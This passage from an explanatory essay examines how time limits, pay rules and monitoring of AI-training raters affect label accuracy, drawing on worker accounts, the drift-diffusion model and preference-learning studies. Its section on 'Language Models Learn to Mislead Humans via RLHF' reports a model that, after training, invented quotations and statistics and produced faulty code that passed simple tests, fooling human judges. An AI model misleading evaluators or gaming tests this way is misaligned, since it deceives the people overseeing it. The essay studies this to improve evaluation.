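Neither the union nor the journalists measured label error or compared labels made under shorter and longer time limits. Raters' accounts of rushing are evidence about how they worked, but experiments are needed to measure how much rushing reduces accuracy.

When raters skip tasks to meet an AET, long answers get fewer labels, as they do under a piece rate, or get labels only from raters who were willing to hurry. Google's raters used to pass specialized content to someone with the right expertise, but a late 2024 policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Under that policy, a rater with five minutes and little knowledge of the subject still has to give a rating.

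In interviews, workers described how managers enforce task times. One did fact-checking all day at five minutes per task for Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies workers to GlobalLogic for Google projects. She said her employer closely monitored her handling time. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of rating projects for Google said, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". According to the worker, he explained that the company hadn't yet secured the project.

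A third person at Digitive worried about being slower than colleagues and said that the uncertainty led people to "drive themselves into the ground". Raters who have to keep up with colleagues can't tell when they are fast enough, as they could with a fixed target such as a 6-minute average, because their colleagues may be speeding up for the same reason. If the vendor then bases its next target on recorded times, raters who skim will reduce the time everyone is allowed.

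### Pay that stops with the timer

Some vendors reportedly pay only for the time allowed for a task. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers had five minutes to review a video for rule violations, even when the video lasted three hours. If the worker took ten minutes, Telus paid for five. At $14 an hour, the rate two Telus workers gave in the same report, that works out to $7 for each hour worked.

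A former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance AI trainers, said that on certain projects a task expired when the maximum time ran out, and workers were paid nothing for it. The former worker also said that on some projects people were expected to average five minutes per task, though they had to read, grade and comment on texts as long as an essay.

The table shows how several such rules apply to a rater paid $15 an hour with a limit of 6 minutes per comparison. As before, careful work takes 12 minutes and skimming takes 4.

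| Rule | Careful rater earns per hour | Skimming rater earns per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for all time worked | $15 | $15 |
| Pay for actual time, up to 6 minutes | $7.50 | $15 |
| Pay for 6 minutes, whatever the actual time | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| No pay for a task that takes over 6 minutes | $0 | $15 |

The third rule is a piece rate of $1.50, even if the vendor advertises the job as $15 an hour. The Telus worker's account fits either the second or the third rule, because it doesn't include what happens when someone finishes early.

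The last rule has its strongest effect just before the deadline. A rater on $20 an hour who is 55 minutes into a task with a one-hour limit will earn almost $20 by submitting any answer within five minutes, but nothing by taking ten minutes to answer carefully. If the software then offers expired tasks to other people, the hardest items will be labeled by those who finish in time, who may be fast readers or skimmers.

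The former Outlier worker also described a project in which people had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Their pay depended on the system's behavior as well as their own effort, which could tempt an honest worker to count a doubtful response as misbehavior, much as the planet hunters paid per mark drew more boxes. This task is quite different from comparing two answers, but it shows that pay on a project with a time limit can differ greatly from ordinary hourly pay.

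### Unpaid time

Raters also spend time waiting for tasks, which timers don't record. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them when no tasks were available. The median respondent reported $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. Adding eight unpaid hours would lower the effective hourly wage to about $11.80.

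Studies of online platform work in general have found larger shares of unpaid time. TIME reported on a study of 250 workers on five platforms that AI companies commonly use, who spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for work and taking tests. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South that put the share at about 34%. Both figures are self-reported. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used software to record how 100 people on Mechanical Turk spent their time across 40,903 tasks, and found that 33% of that time was unpaid.

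Unpaid time spent reading training material and instructions is more likely to affect labels than time spent waiting, which lowers a rater's income but doesn't necessarily affect the labels. About a quarter of respondents to the union survey were not paid for training, including 56% of independent contractors. A WeLocalize rater in Ohio said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it. A fact checker in Florida said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession.

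Suppose a rater spends half an hour without pay reading revised guidelines and then works for two hours at $15 an hour. The effective wage is $12 an hour, while a colleague who ignores the revision gets the full $15. If many raters ignore it to save time, they will judge by the old rules and make the same mistakes. A timer that keeps running while the rater consults the guidelines has much the same effect.

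### Suspension and removal

How threatening a target is depends partly on how well raters understand it. In the union survey, only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Vendors had suspended 31% of all respondents at some point, usually without pay. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months and got only what seemed to be a template reply from support staff. The worker regained access when a manager intervened, and concluded that an automated system had made a mistake.

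At Mercor, the project team decides whom to remove, and support staff can't overturn the decision. A removed worker may ask the project lead for background. The journalist Josh Dzieza, who spoke with dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, wrote that earning decent money requires satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

Raters who don't know whether speed or quality matters more will probably focus on speed, because the timer is on the screen during every task, while they learn how their quality was judged late, if at all. A vendor that cares equally about both may therefore still get faster and less careful work.

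Workers can also lose projects in ways that seem arbitrary. A writer named Fowler, whose account Longreads featured, started and lost work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". *Breaking Even April 15* (2026), from the newsletter Breaking Even This Week, reviewed 293 posts on a Reddit forum for Outlier workers. About a third concerned a project that was winding down, and some people reported losing access in the middle of a task. Such posts come from people upset enough to write, and nobody has verified them.

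If a project is likely to end within weeks whatever the rater does, meeting the target protects little future income. The $174 cost of a slow week in the earlier example would shrink, and so would the income lost by being caught skimming. Insecure work can therefore weaken both the reason to hurry and the reason to be careful. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the vendor detects slowness more readily than poor judgment, and slowness is much easier to detect.

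Vendors can also cut pay. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that in November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that had some 5,000 workers at its peak, and offered workers a similar project at a base rate of $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor attributed the lower rate to a steadier supply of tasks and a higher cap on weekly hours. The workers had been analyzing videos for platforms such as Instagram and Facebook, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. At $16 an hour, they would have had to work 31% more hours to earn as much as before.

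Other workers in the industry earn much more. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that around 30,000 people do hourly work for Mercor. Fortune (2026) found posted rates of $10 to $150 an hour, and Mercor claims to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day. That works out to about 23,000 paid hours a day, or less than an hour per person, although many of the 30,000 may be between projects or working part-time by choice. One journalist told Nieman Lab that she worked close to full-time on Outlier at about $35 an hour and recommended it to others.

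### Why vendors set limits

Vendors have good reasons to monitor how long raters work. Under hourly pay, a rater who skims for 4 minutes and then does something else for 8 costs as much as one who judges carefully for 12. In the planet-hunting experiment, people paid by the minute also spent more of their time idle than people paid by the graph.

A vendor also needs an expected time per task to quote a price and promise a delivery date. If a developer orders 50,000 comparisons within four weeks, the vendor needs about 63 full-time raters at 12 minutes per comparison and about 42 at 8 minutes. Competition pushes the expected time down, since a vendor that assumes 8 minutes can undercut one that assumes 12. The manager's warning at Digitive fits this pattern, because he linked faster work to a contract the company had not yet won.

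Vendors have more reason to set time limits when experts are expensive. On December 4, 2026, Surge AI was the best-paying platform for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, with a median advertised rate of $300 an hour, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs. At that rate, a careful judgment that takes 12 minutes costs $60, and a doctor who spends another ten minutes checking a dose adds $50. The extra check may well be worth the money to the developer, but a vendor paid a fixed price per label would find it hard to justify.

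Mercor cites fraud as a reason for monitoring its contractors. According to Futurism, they must install time-tracking software, which a spokeswoman said was meant to ensure they weren't cutting corners. Unlike a record of time per task, such software can in principle show whether a worker is reading slowly or has stepped away, so a vendor that uses it has less need for a short time limit.

Monitoring also raises privacy concerns. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over the data that Outlier collects from its workers, including through screen monitoring. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Monitoring could replace time pressure, but it may also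 add to it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that US workers who reported more intensive electronic monitoring of their productivity also reported more pressure to work faster than they considered healthy or safe. The survey covered workers in general and can't show that monitoring caused the pressure, since employers who want faster work may also monitor more.

A looser time limit would address many of the vendors' concerns. A vendor could time careful raters on a sample of each kind of comparison and set the limit near the longest times. If careful work averages 12 minutes but one comparison in twenty takes more than 25, a 25-minute limit would still catch raters who had left for lunch, while giving careful raters time to read most long answers in full. Raters could ask for more time on the few comparisons that take longer, without losing pay.

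## How accuracy falls as raters speed up

Since the 1970s, psychologists have used the drift-diffusion model to study how hurrying affects decisions. The model describes how a person chooses between two options and when they stop thinking. It predicts that people who decide faster make more mistakes, which is known as the speed-accuracy trade-off.

### Drift and threshold

In the model, the rater comparing two answers about a student loan starts out undecided, and everything they notice moves the balance of evidence a little toward one answer. On average it moves toward the better answer, meaning the one this rater would choose with unlimited time. The average speed of this movement is the drift, v. Noise, such as a misread sentence, also pushes the balance back and forth. Once the balance reaches a threshold, a, on either side, the rater stops and picks the answer on that side.

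The drift is high when one answer is clearly better or the rater knows the subject well. The threshold reflects how sure the rater wants to be before clicking. With noise of standard size,

chance of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as va grows. The table shows the results for a fairly difficult comparison with v = 0.5.

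| Threshold (a) | Mean decision time | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 2 | 3.05 | 88% |
| 3 | 5.43 | 95% |

A rater who lowers the threshold from 2 to 1 saves 70% of the decision time and loses 15 percentage points of accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 2.4 units of time and gains only 7 points, so extra care has diminishing returns.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that the formula for correct choices is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2va. If raters halve their threshold (a), a reward model trained on their labels will learn a score difference half as large. In this model, haste therefore works like the kind of low effort that shrinks the difference between two answers.

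People decide more slowly but more accurately when instructions stress accuracy over speed, a common laboratory result described in *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* (Zhang and Rowe, 2014). The usual explanation is that the instructions move the threshold while practice raises the drift, though Zhang and Rowe note that recent studies have challenged it. Rewards, by contrast, made people both faster and more accurate in a perceptual task reported in *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, which a lower threshold alone could not do.

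### Why piece rates and timers lower the threshold

Suppose one unit of time is a minute, and reading both answers takes five minutes before the rater starts to decide. At $3 per comparison, a rater with a threshold of 2 earns about $22 an hour, one with a threshold of 1 earns $30, and one who reads and then guesses earns $36. Every reduction in the threshold raises the hourly wage. Even if the vendor could identify the correct labels and paid only for those, the rater would earn more with a threshold of 1 ($22) than with a threshold of 2 (just under $20), because the pay from completing more comparisons would exceed the pay lost to extra errors.

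Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a productivity target can have the same effect. If the target is an average of 6 minutes per comparison, the rater has one minute left to decide after reading. Deciding that quickly requires a threshold of about 1.04, at which 74% of choices are correct.

A time limit on each task lowers accuracy more than a target for the average time per task, even when both allow the same number of minutes. With a threshold of 2, a rater takes 3.05 minutes on average and is right 88% of the time. If the software instead cuts off every decision at 3.05 minutes, the rater can be right at most 81% of the time, even by using every second and then choosing whichever answer is ahead. Reaching 88% under such a limit would take about 5.6 minutes per decision.

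Vendors can recover much of the accuracy lost to speed by combining several raters' labels, but having one rater take longer can work better. In the model, three raters with a threshold of 1 use 2.8 minutes of decision time in total, and their majority verdict is right 82% of the time. One rater with a threshold of 2 is right more often in about the same time, and only one person has to read the answers. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long people could view images they had to classify, and found that combining several people's labels preserved quality. However, it also raises the concern that people under a time limit may all rely on the same shortcut.

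### Quick choices as a sign of strong preference

A quick choice can also mean that the person has a clear preference, because in the model a high drift leads to a fast decision. A single label doesn't show how strong the preference is, and even many labels show little about this when they all agree. With a threshold of 1, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time at a drift of v = 2 and 99.97% of the time at v = 4. Ten labels on each pair would probably be unanimous in both cases, but the mean decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25.

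To use this information, Li and colleagues count a choice of option 1 as +1 and a choice of option 2 as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time, which gives v/a. They tested the method on a preference-based bandit, a system that chooses which pairs to show a person and tries to find their favorite option in limited time. For each participant in three datasets of real choices, they fitted the drift-diffusion model and used it to simulate the system questioning that person. Adding decision times consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong favorite. The times helped mostly on pairs where the person had a strong preference and added little on closely matched pairs. Because the simulation relied on the model, it couldn't test how well the model describes people.

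Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to reward models. Dividing choices by estimated times is risky, because underestimating the time by 10% inflates the estimated preference by 11%. Their method corrects for this using a rough first estimate of the preference, based on the choices alone. If that first estimate is 10% too high, the final error in this example is about 1%. In tests on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, the method produced a more accurate reward model than choices alone. However, they simulated both the choices and the times, using an existing reward model in place of people.

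Response times may also help estimate the average preference when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer 1 (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer answer 2 (v = −2). With a threshold of 1, answer 1 wins 52% of the choices, although the average preference favors answer 2. The minority also decides about twice as fast. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) showed how to use such differences in speed to recover the average preference without knowing who gave which label. Their result leaves open whether an assistant should follow the average preference or the majority.

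A test of the method used 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. The method scored about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match with the direction of the true average preference. Using choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement.

The improvement was larger in a test by Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They used data from 42 people choosing between gambles that each paid out one of two foods at random. After seeing 16 examples, a model predicted the choices of people left out of its training data. Its accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them.

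Unlike these tests, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used people's comparisons of AI answers. They came from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 answer pairs that also records the time spent on each label. The method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference seems and trains the reward model to reproduce both the ranking and the choices. Because some people read faster than others and long answers take longer, it compares times only within the same rater and among texts of similar length. The researchers then scored the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate test of how well such models judge answers.

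| Signal used to rank preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers for ranking preference strength, and worse than ignoring strength altogether. The method improved the reward model when it used rater agreement to rank strength instead, so the method wasn't at fault. In separate tests with simulated response times, it matched the standard method with only 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the recorded times were too crude, because they included the time raters spent scoring each answer on several qualities and justifying their choice. Cleaner measurements might work better, but nobody has yet shown that response times help on real comparisons of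 AI answers.

Pay and time pressure can also distort estimates of preference strength that use response times. The ratio of choice to time gives preference strength divided by the threshold (v/a), so a rater who halves the threshold appears to have preferences twice as strong. A developer who used response times without correcting for this would give extra weight to the most rushed labels. Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters share one threshold, but acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's focus varies.

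### Why minimum-time filters discard good labels

Many researchers delete labels that took less than some minimum time, because they treat speed as a sign of carelessness. In the model, however, expertise can also make a rater fast. The table compares a careful rater, an expert and a hurried rater on an easy pair and a hard one. The expert's evidence builds up twice as fast as the careful rater's, and the hurried rater has a low threshold.

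| Rater | Time on easy pair | Time on hard pair | Correct on easy pair | Correct on hard pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (a = 2) | 1.00 | 3.70 | over 99% | 73% |
| Expert (a = 2, double drift) | 0.50 | 3.05 | over 99% | 88% |
| Hurried (a = 0.5) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 88% | 56% |

A minimum of 0.6 would remove most of the hurried rater's labels, but also many of the expert's labels on easy pairs, which are nearly all correct. If the vendor also rejects the work, experts will learn to wait before clicking.

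A low minimum time can work well as a filter for poor work. *Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022) had people score how acceptable sentences were, and excluded anyone who spent less than 350 seconds on 100 sentences. That minimum is 3.5 seconds per sentence, enough to read only 14 words at 240 words a minute. The rule excluded about 5% of people, and a separate check on the scores mostly confirmed that the filters had caught poor work. Raising the minimum further caught few additional bad raters.

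Other filters were much stricter. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a project on emotions in news headlines, excluded labels made in under 10 seconds in its first phase, when the average was 15 seconds. In the second phase, the minimum and the average were both 70 seconds (the average was reported as 1.17 minutes). If a few slow raters pulled that average up, as often happens, the rule would have removed more than half of the labels.

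Raters also adapt to minimum-time rules. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of people on Mechanical Turk, found that 41.5% work on something else until the required minimum time has passed. Another 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they answered too fast. The survey concluded that time-based filters are "largely unhelpful and counterproductive". When raters wait out the minimum this way, the recorded times also become less useful for other purposes.

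Comparisons between people give little support for strict filters on speed. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), where people answered questions about the content of videos, those who took longer found slightly more of what was there. Time explained only about 5% of the variation in how much they found, and almost none of the variation in the share of their positive answers that were right. Rushing may still reduce accuracy, because fast people may also be more skilled, which would partly offset the harm. The pattern also varied by item in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), where people matched names in a text to database entries. Slower people were more accurate on some items and less accurate on others, and on some items time made no difference. Overall, the fastest and slowest judgments were both less accurate than those in between.

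A better test compares each rater's own times on easy and hard items. In the table above, the careful rater takes almost four times as long on the hard pair and the expert six times as long, but the hurried rater takes only a third longer. Golden questions make this test more informative, especially if some are hard. With enough of them, a researcher can estimate drift (v) and threshold (a) separately, because the share of correct answers gives their product, va, and the response times then give their ratio, v/a. *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* takes a similar approach, applying the drift-diffusion model to questionnaires that people answer during their daily lives, because a fast response alone could have several causes.

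Some researchers already combine speed with other signs of careless rating. For comparisons of long videos, *SLVMEval* (2026) flagged people who were consistently among the fastest 10%, contradicted the others on easy cases or had very low accuracy. The researchers reviewed people with several of these signs by hand before excluding anyone, and removed 227 in total. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. One person worked fast enough to raise doubts about their attention, but the researchers kept that person's ratings because they considered them a valid and stable part of the range of human taste. However, stability, like self-consistency, is weak evidence of careful reading.

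### Where the model fits long answers badly

Researchers typically use the drift-diffusion model for very fast choices between two options. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* cites a task lasting several seconds as an exception. A rater comparing two long answers may need ten minutes, most of it spent reading and looking things up.

The model usually treats reading as a fixed delay before the decision begins. Sawarni and colleagues note that this is common for images, but with language the delay may depend on the text. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 600 words take over three minutes longer to read than two answers of 200 words. That gap is larger than the 2.1 minutes a rater saves by lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 in the earlier example. Unless the analysis accounts for length, quick choices between short answers will look like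 clear preferences. Raters in a hurry can also save time by skipping paragraphs, which the model doesn't distinguish from deciding with less evidence.

Raters also don't get evidence from a long answer at a steady rate. In the student loan example, a rater who stops before the fourth paragraph can't catch the false tax claim, however carefully they read, and what they have seen favors the wrong answer. Accuracy could then stay flat as the time limit shrinks and drop suddenly once raters no longer reach the important passage. It could even fall below 50%, which the formula for correct choices rules out when the drift favors the better answer.

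One reading experiment found little benefit from a modest increase in time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people had 60 seconds to judge which answer to a question about a passage was right, and some also saw written arguments about the answers. When several in that group complained that they couldn't read everything, the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the items, but accuracy rose only very slightly. A later increase to 120 seconds helped most when people saw the passage without arguments. The complaints were a poor guide to how much the limit lowered accuracy, although 90 seconds may have been too short to make a difference.

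More detailed records could show what raters do with their time. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded people's gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while they read chatbot answers, including which character of the text they were looking at. Such a record could distinguish a rater who spent four minutes on the opening paragraphs from one who spent that time checking the tax claim.

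## What raters judge by when they cannot read everything

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, two 500-word answers take 4 minutes and 12 seconds to read, not counting the prompt or any fact-checking. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so a slow reader needs almost six minutes and a fast one a little over three.

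Under the three-minute limit that Bloomberg reported, an average reader would get through the first answer and less than half of the second. With five minutes, the same reader would finish both answers and have 48 seconds left to read the prompt, look anything up and decide.

### What a hurried rater leaves out

Raters who are short of time probably skip fact-checking first, because it takes a long time and the label doesn't show whether they did it. In the student loan example, looking up the tax rule took as long as reading both answers. Some guidelines even encourage raters to rush this step. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters marked the passages they liked and disliked in two answers that drew on the same document, but the guidelines told them to "briefly skim" the document. A rater who only skims the document could easily miss a claim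 that contradicts it.

A rater can also save time by not finishing the answers. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The text was blurry until the reader moved the mouse over it, so software could log which words each person uncovered and for how long. People rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, even though the answers averaged only about 136 words and the instructions asked for careful reading. Everyone received a fixed $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so skipping text raised their hourly wage, as it does under any piece rate.

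The remaining way to read less is to read only one answer closely. On average, people skipped 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 words of the one they chose. They may have stopped reading an answer because it was clearly worse, or rejected it partly because they had read less of it. Of the people who went back to reread something, 74% finished on the answer they then chose, which suggests that many had already decided and were confirming their choice.

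Skipping text was not associated with more disagreement. Raters who agreed with each other had uncovered 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had uncovered 57%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. That may be true for short answers, but two raters who both stop reading before a false claim will probably still agree.

### Satisficing and the longer answer

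The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for accepting the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A rater satisfices by settling on the first judgment that seems reasonable. The rater can see a long answer's length and layout at once and pick up its tone within a few sentences. A false claim may take minutes to reach and longer to check, so a rater who stops early decides mostly by length, layout and tone.

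Picking the longer answer can be a sensible way to work. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, and a careful 12-minute comparison identifies the better answer in 85%. A rater who always picks the longer answer is right 65% of the time and needs only ten seconds per pair. Few people on a piece rate would spend nearly 12 more minutes on each pair to raise their accuracy by 20 percentage points. But this is a problem for the developer, because every mistake this rater makes favors the longer answer.

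Experienced professionals also seem to rely on length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers judge legal documents that an AI model had written at three levels of quality. The researchers asked them to spend at most 20 minutes on each judgment, but the median comparison took only 1.92 minutes. That is enough time to read about 460 words, yet in half of the comparisons one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. Each lawyer saw the same three documents in three pairings, so some reading carried over, but at that pace a lawyer could read only about 1,400 words across all three comparisons.

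The lawyers preferred the excellent document to the weaker one 66.9% of the time. Because the excellent document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, Yang and colleagues ran a second test to separate the effects of quality and length. They replaced the weaker document with a new one that was longer than the excellent document by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the replacement had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons. They had chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of their original comparisons, but chose it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

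If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent document would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length, halfway between the two results. About two thirds of its original 20-point lead over chance would be associated with length. Some of that may still reflect quality, because a longer draft can cover more points.

The size of the length difference had little effect on the lawyers' choices in the original pairs. They preferred the better, longer document 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If they had been weighing the extra content, a thousand more words should have swayed them more than a hundred. They seem more likely to have used a rule of thumb that longer is better, though not always, since they chose the shorter document in a third of all pairs.

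Length has a weaker influence in some other data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and that length alone predicted their choices poorly. But in comparisons of answers to clinical questions, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the points that matter for safety. Both results are observational, and the longer answers may have differed in other ways.

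### Layout and position

Answers with headings and lists are usually longer, so the effect of layout is hard to separate from the effect of length. Yang and colleagues changed the length of documents but did not test layout on its own. A direct test would be to show raters the same text with and without headings. If the structured answer about the student loan won less often without its headings, the difference would be due to layout.

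De Langis and colleagues recorded how people read pairs of answers placed on the screen in random order, and these raters chose neither position significantly more often. This is reassuring for answers of 136 words, which most people can at least start reading. Position could matter more with two 500-word answers and a three-minute limit, because a rater who reads in order will run out of time partway through the second.

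### Confident tone and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the best-known experiment on tone, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first had one group of people rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them by AI models, and another group mark specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less.

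The raters were paying enough attention to notice when an answer didn't match its prompt. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, the raters scored it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, although appearing under the wrong prompt doesn't make an answer less true. Their poor overall impression seems to have influenced their judgment of factual accuracy.

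In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority, and in simple or complex language. People recruited online marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
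|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while the raters found errors in less than a third as many. Raters also missed more of the places where an assertive answer misstated the prompt, marking 2.6% of assertive answers for this while the researchers marked 19.3%.

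Complex language had less effect. Raters reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, and missed most of them in both. Fluency, meaning correct grammar and spelling, hardly distinguished the answers, because only about 1% of the texts in the first experiment contained such mistakes. It probably distinguishes current AI answers even less.

The raters had little time to check facts. They earned £0.60 for marking errors in a pair of answers, and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so at least half of them must have spent under 2 minutes and 46 seconds on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers, look for seven kinds of error and, according to the instructions, look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

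The study has only 300 checked answers, about 60 for each style, so 24.6% is about 14 answers and 12.5% is about six. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own marks as a useful estimate that is not strictly unbiased. Most importantly, they offered the same pay for every style of answer and never varied the time. The results show that people working at this pace miss more errors when an answer sounds confident, but not how many of those errors they would have caught with more time.

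### Judging answers under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to spot. They had people judge answers from the same model before and after this training, without telling them which was which. In one task, 35 judges read the model's answer to a question about a long text, along with its supporting argument, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They could consult the full text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

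For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, to imitate the few simple tests people tended to write. A false approval occurs when a judge accepts a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | False approvals, before and after training | All mistaken judgments, before and after |
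|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Judges in the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after training. The students spent 558 seconds on the programs after training, compared with 540 before.

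The trained model's arguments were easier to believe. It invented supporting quotations and statistics that sounded relevant, and argued consistently for a wrong answer where the earlier model had often contradicted itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and they passed the simple tests that judges wrote. A judge with three minutes and a text of several thousand words can check whether an argument is consistent much more easily than whether a quotation is genuine.

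In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the training. They found that the training code had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models didn't see the text at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave it and the reward model the full text, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not retest the other reading setup or the programming task.

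They also did not repeat the tests with human judges, so the figures on false approvals still hold for those judges and those answers. But it is now in doubt whether ordinary training produces answers that mislead people this much. The larger problem for judging the effect of haste is that Wen and colleagues used the same time limit before and after training. They measured how much worse judges did on more persuasive answers, so we can't estimate from their experiment how much better the judges would have done with thirty minutes.

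### Smaller checks and AI assistance

If reading takes too long, a developer can try to make it easier. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen that splits each answer into single claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims in the two answers. They asked 160 people to compare five pairs of chatbot answers with this screen and five with an ordinary one. People's choices matched the dataset's existing labels 66.3% of the time with the new screen and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The answers in each pair differed by no more than 30 words, so the improvement can't have come from choosing the longer answer.

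People also took an average of 18 seconds longer on each pair with the new screen, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time. They may have taken longer because the screen held their attention or because they needed to get used to it. Shi and colleagues could have separated the effect of the screen from the effect of the extra time by adding a third group that used the ordinary screen but had to take 18 seconds longer on each pair. They also warn that their method is poorly suited to judging tone, style or the coherence of a whole answer.

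Another way to split the work is to score each answer against a checklist. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did this for some tasks, using lists that legal experts had written. Scoring one document took a median of 4.73 minutes, more than twice as long as comparing two. The lawyers scored the better document higher only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% accuracy for direct comparisons. The test may have been unfair to checklists, because any method that discourages people from rewarding length will seem less accurate when the better document is nearly always the longer one.

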